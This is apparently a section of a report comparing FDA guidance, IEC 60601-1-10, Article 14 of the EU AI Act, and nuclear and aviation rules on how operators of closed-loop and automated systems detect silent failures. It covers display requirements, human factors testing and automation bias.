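The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. Its main document on closed-loop devices is *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The document uses "should" for recommendations, which are non-binding, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

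The law is much more general. It requires manufacturers to control how they design a device, verify that it meets its specifications and validate that it meets users' needs. Since February 2026, most of the detail has come from ISO 13485, an international quality standard that FDA wrote into its regulation. The maker of a vasopressor pump therefore has to validate the pump's screen, but showing past doses on it is only a recommendation.

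FDA's guidance on physiologic closed-loop control devices followed a public workshop in October 2015. In announcing the workshop, FDA wrote that moving decisions from clinicians to devices "may or may not introduce new risks to patients" (*Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Devices*, 2015). The agenda included fault detection, fallback modes and "operational transparency". By 2023, FDA listed a lack of operational transparency and automation bias among the hazards that automation can cause. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that FDA also added risks and examples of devices to the final version after manufacturers commented on a draft.

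### What the screen should show

The FDA warns that a closed-loop device may mask a patient's decline, so the alarm that would have sounded without the device does not go off. The interface should therefore show how much treatment the device is giving and has given, with alarms if necessary. This history can also reveal oscillation.

When the device changes mode, it should show the user why, which mode it is in now and what they need to know to take over. In FDA's example, a drug-delivery device's sensor disconnects. The device continues delivery at a predetermined rate and displays the amount of drug it gave under automatic control, the history of the patient's vital signs, the reason for the change and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, it prompts the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime.

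This is close to the handover described earlier, but a "predetermined" fallback rate may not match what the patient needs. If the manufacturer sets the rate at 2 units a minute, the bleeding patient who needed 5.75 units will lose 3.75 × 4 = 15 mmHg of pressure.

FDA also wants the device to warn when it is approaching its safe limits or can't control the variable. One example is a delivery rate that has been at its maximum "for longer than expected" without reaching the target. The manufacturer decides how long that is, and the choice matters a great deal. In the earlier example of a slow bleed, these are the times at which different warnings would come:

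| Warning | Minutes after the bleed begins |
|---|---|
| The dose has risen by half | 4 |
| The dose has reached 80% of the maximum | 24 |
| The dose has been at the maximum for five minutes | 37 |
| The pressure is low (the ordinary alarm) | 47 |

A manufacturer could reasonably describe any of the first three as following FDA's advice, although the third comes 33 minutes later than the first.

For fallback modes that depend on the user, FDA recommends considering the user's reaction time and the time needed to prevent a hazardous situation. This is the first section's comparison of response time with time to harm, but FDA gives no numbers. A single deadline would make little sense for guidance that covers insulin pumps, ventilators and devices that regulate body temperature, though FDA could have asked each manufacturer to state one for its own device.

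### Showing that users will intervene

The most demanding advice concerns devices whose instructions rely on the user to recognise an unsafe condition and step in. For these devices, FDA wants human factors test results showing that relying on the user adequately controls the risk. A manual instruction such as "monitor the patient at all times" is not enough.

The FDA recommends test scenarios and follow-up surveys that can detect complacency and automation bias. The scenarios matter more, because people can't report a failure they never noticed. But the FDA leaves the manufacturer to decide how long the device should work reliably in a scenario before it fails, and what share of users may miss the failure.

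Manufacturers usually run these tests in simulation, where they can cover every critical task. FDA says they may also need to test during real clinical use, because errors in using automation can be hard to predict. It recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur and the device enters a fallback mode. Real use can reveal habits that a simulator would not, such as nurses silencing a particular message. However, silent failures are too rare for an ordinary clinical study to measure how often people miss them.

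The FDA says in its training advice that it may be important for trainees to experience complacency, automation bias, automation failures and failed alerts. This fits the experiments on diagnostic aids, in which students who had experienced failures checked more carefully. The FDA also says users should learn to recognise when the controller is nearing its limits.

The FDA advises that test participants have the same training as real users, but this can make the test unrealistic if the training includes a simulated failure. Participants who train in the morning and are tested in the afternoon will be far more alert than an anaesthetist who trained a year ago. A long gap between training and test would give a more realistic result.

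### What IEC 60601-1-10 adds

FDA repeatedly refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for developing closed-loop controllers. The current edition (IEC, 2020) uses "shall" for what a manufacturer must do to comply and "should" for recommendations. FDA accepts equivalent methods, so in the United States a manufacturer can depart even from a "shall" requirement.

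The standard makes the general advice concrete by requiring the manufacturer to analyse what could disturb the controller and to specify how the system responds, for example how quickly it settles after a change of target and how far it overshoots. These specifications are measurable, but they don't cover the operator's performance.

The 2020 amendment also lists the values that matter to the operator and to later investigators. Under IEC (2020), a device must be able to log at least:

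- the target
- the controller's order or the treatment actually delivered
- the controlled variable or the sensor's measurement of it
- any other patient measurement that the controller uses

The clause on usability lists the current values of the same four things.

Because of the "or" in the second item, a log of the ordered rate alone would comply with this list, but it would hide the failure of a pump that had stopped receiving commands. A list of current values also does little to help operators detect masking, because they need a trend to see it. FDA's advice to show past and present quantities delivered is better on both points.

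FDA's list of what the log should record includes mode changes, the user's inputs and interventions, and anything else investigators would need to find the root cause. Even a full log may not reveal a slipped transducer unless it includes an independent cuff reading.

CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, adopted the amendment unchanged as *EN 60601-1-10:2008/A2:2021* and required its members to withdraw conflicting national standards by July 2024. The amendment was not harmonised under the EU's former medical device directive, so complying with it did not create a legal presumption that a device met that directive.

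### Machine learning and later FDA documents

IEC 60601-1-10 covers controllers of every type, including neural networks. In its guidance, the FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning but suggests that manufacturers discuss such designs with the agency. It asks them to describe the model, how they trained it and whether the data represent the patients who will use the device. None of this concerns how an operator would notice that a learned controller has gone wrong.

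FDA has begun to fill that gap with draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025. *FDA's human factors expectations for AI-enabled software functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes the draft as giving fairly detailed advice on interface design, use-related risks and validation testing. The head of FDA's device centre has said that it plans to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

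In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's basic idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A system that starts treatment by itself would rank high on independence, as it would on a scale of the degree of automation. According to Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026), FDA has also drafted guidance on surgical robots and planned a workshop on those with autonomous or remote capabilities.

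Final FDA guidance from 2026 affects which test results the agency sees. Under it, manufacturers decide whether to submit human factors test data partly by considering how complex the interface is, how long people have used it and how well existing measures control the risks. FDA still recommends that manufacturers keep human factors information they don't submit, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026). The guidance does not replace guidance on particular devices, as RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* explains. The maker of a closed-loop pump that relies on the user to catch failures should therefore still submit evidence that users catch them.

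### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
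- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

The first ability is the most relevant to early detection, and an interface designer can do a lot to support it. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. In Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, many students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check, so a provider that only adds a warning about automation bias to the manual probably does little to help users catch errors.

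The requirement for a safe state would probably rule out a stop button that simply cuts off a vasopressor.

The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so an ordinary PID controller probably falls outside the Act, while a controller that learned its dosing policy from data would be covered. Article 14 could therefore apply to a silent failure in one pump but not to the same failure in another.

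The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act as adopted in 2024 put medical devices in this second group if an outside body has to assess them.

### Nuclear plants and aircraft

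US nuclear regulation requires control rooms to reflect up-to-date human factors principles, but leaves the details to guidance. The design guidelines that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use in their reviews are not binding on plant owners. The guidance on automatic systems by O'Hara and colleagues is part of this advice. The commission's guidance also recommends testing the finished control room in a simulator with whole crews, including in scenarios with failed equipment, against pass-or-fail criteria that the applicant sets beforehand. If regulators made a similar request for closed-loop devices, manufacturers would have to commit to a standard before seeing the results.

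Aviation has more specific binding rules. To get a large airliner certified in the United States, its maker must show that the autopilot system indicates its current mode and any change of mode, and the position of a selector switch doesn't count as an indication. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a timely visual and audible warning. These rules address stops that the system signals and some mode errors, but an indication is not always enough, as the Asiana crash showed.

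Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on testing autopilots, a test pilot simulating a malfunction during cruise waits three seconds after the point at which a pilot would recognise the problem before recovering the aircraft. This checks that the aircraft is still recoverable if the pilot reacts slowly, but it doesn't cover the time taken to notice the problem, which was far longer than three seconds for the captain of the China Airlines 747.

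### Legal force and measurable limits

| Text | Legal force | Measurable limit |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on closed-loop devices | Recommendation | None for detection |
| US quality regulation for devices | Binding | None for detection |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Binding on those who claim to comply, or where a law requires it | The manufacturer specifies the controller's response |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | None for detection |
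| US nuclear review guidance | Recommendation | The applicant sets its own test criteria |
| US rules on airliner autopilots | Binding | A "timely" warning, with no number |
| US guidance on testing autopilots | Recommendation | Three seconds in cruise, counted from recognition |

None of these texts limits how long operators may take to notice a silent failure or what share of them may miss it. A manufacturer can set both limits for its own device. For the vasopressor pump, for example, it could require that at least 95% of anaesthetists notice a slipped transducer within three minutes, and publish this target before testing begins.
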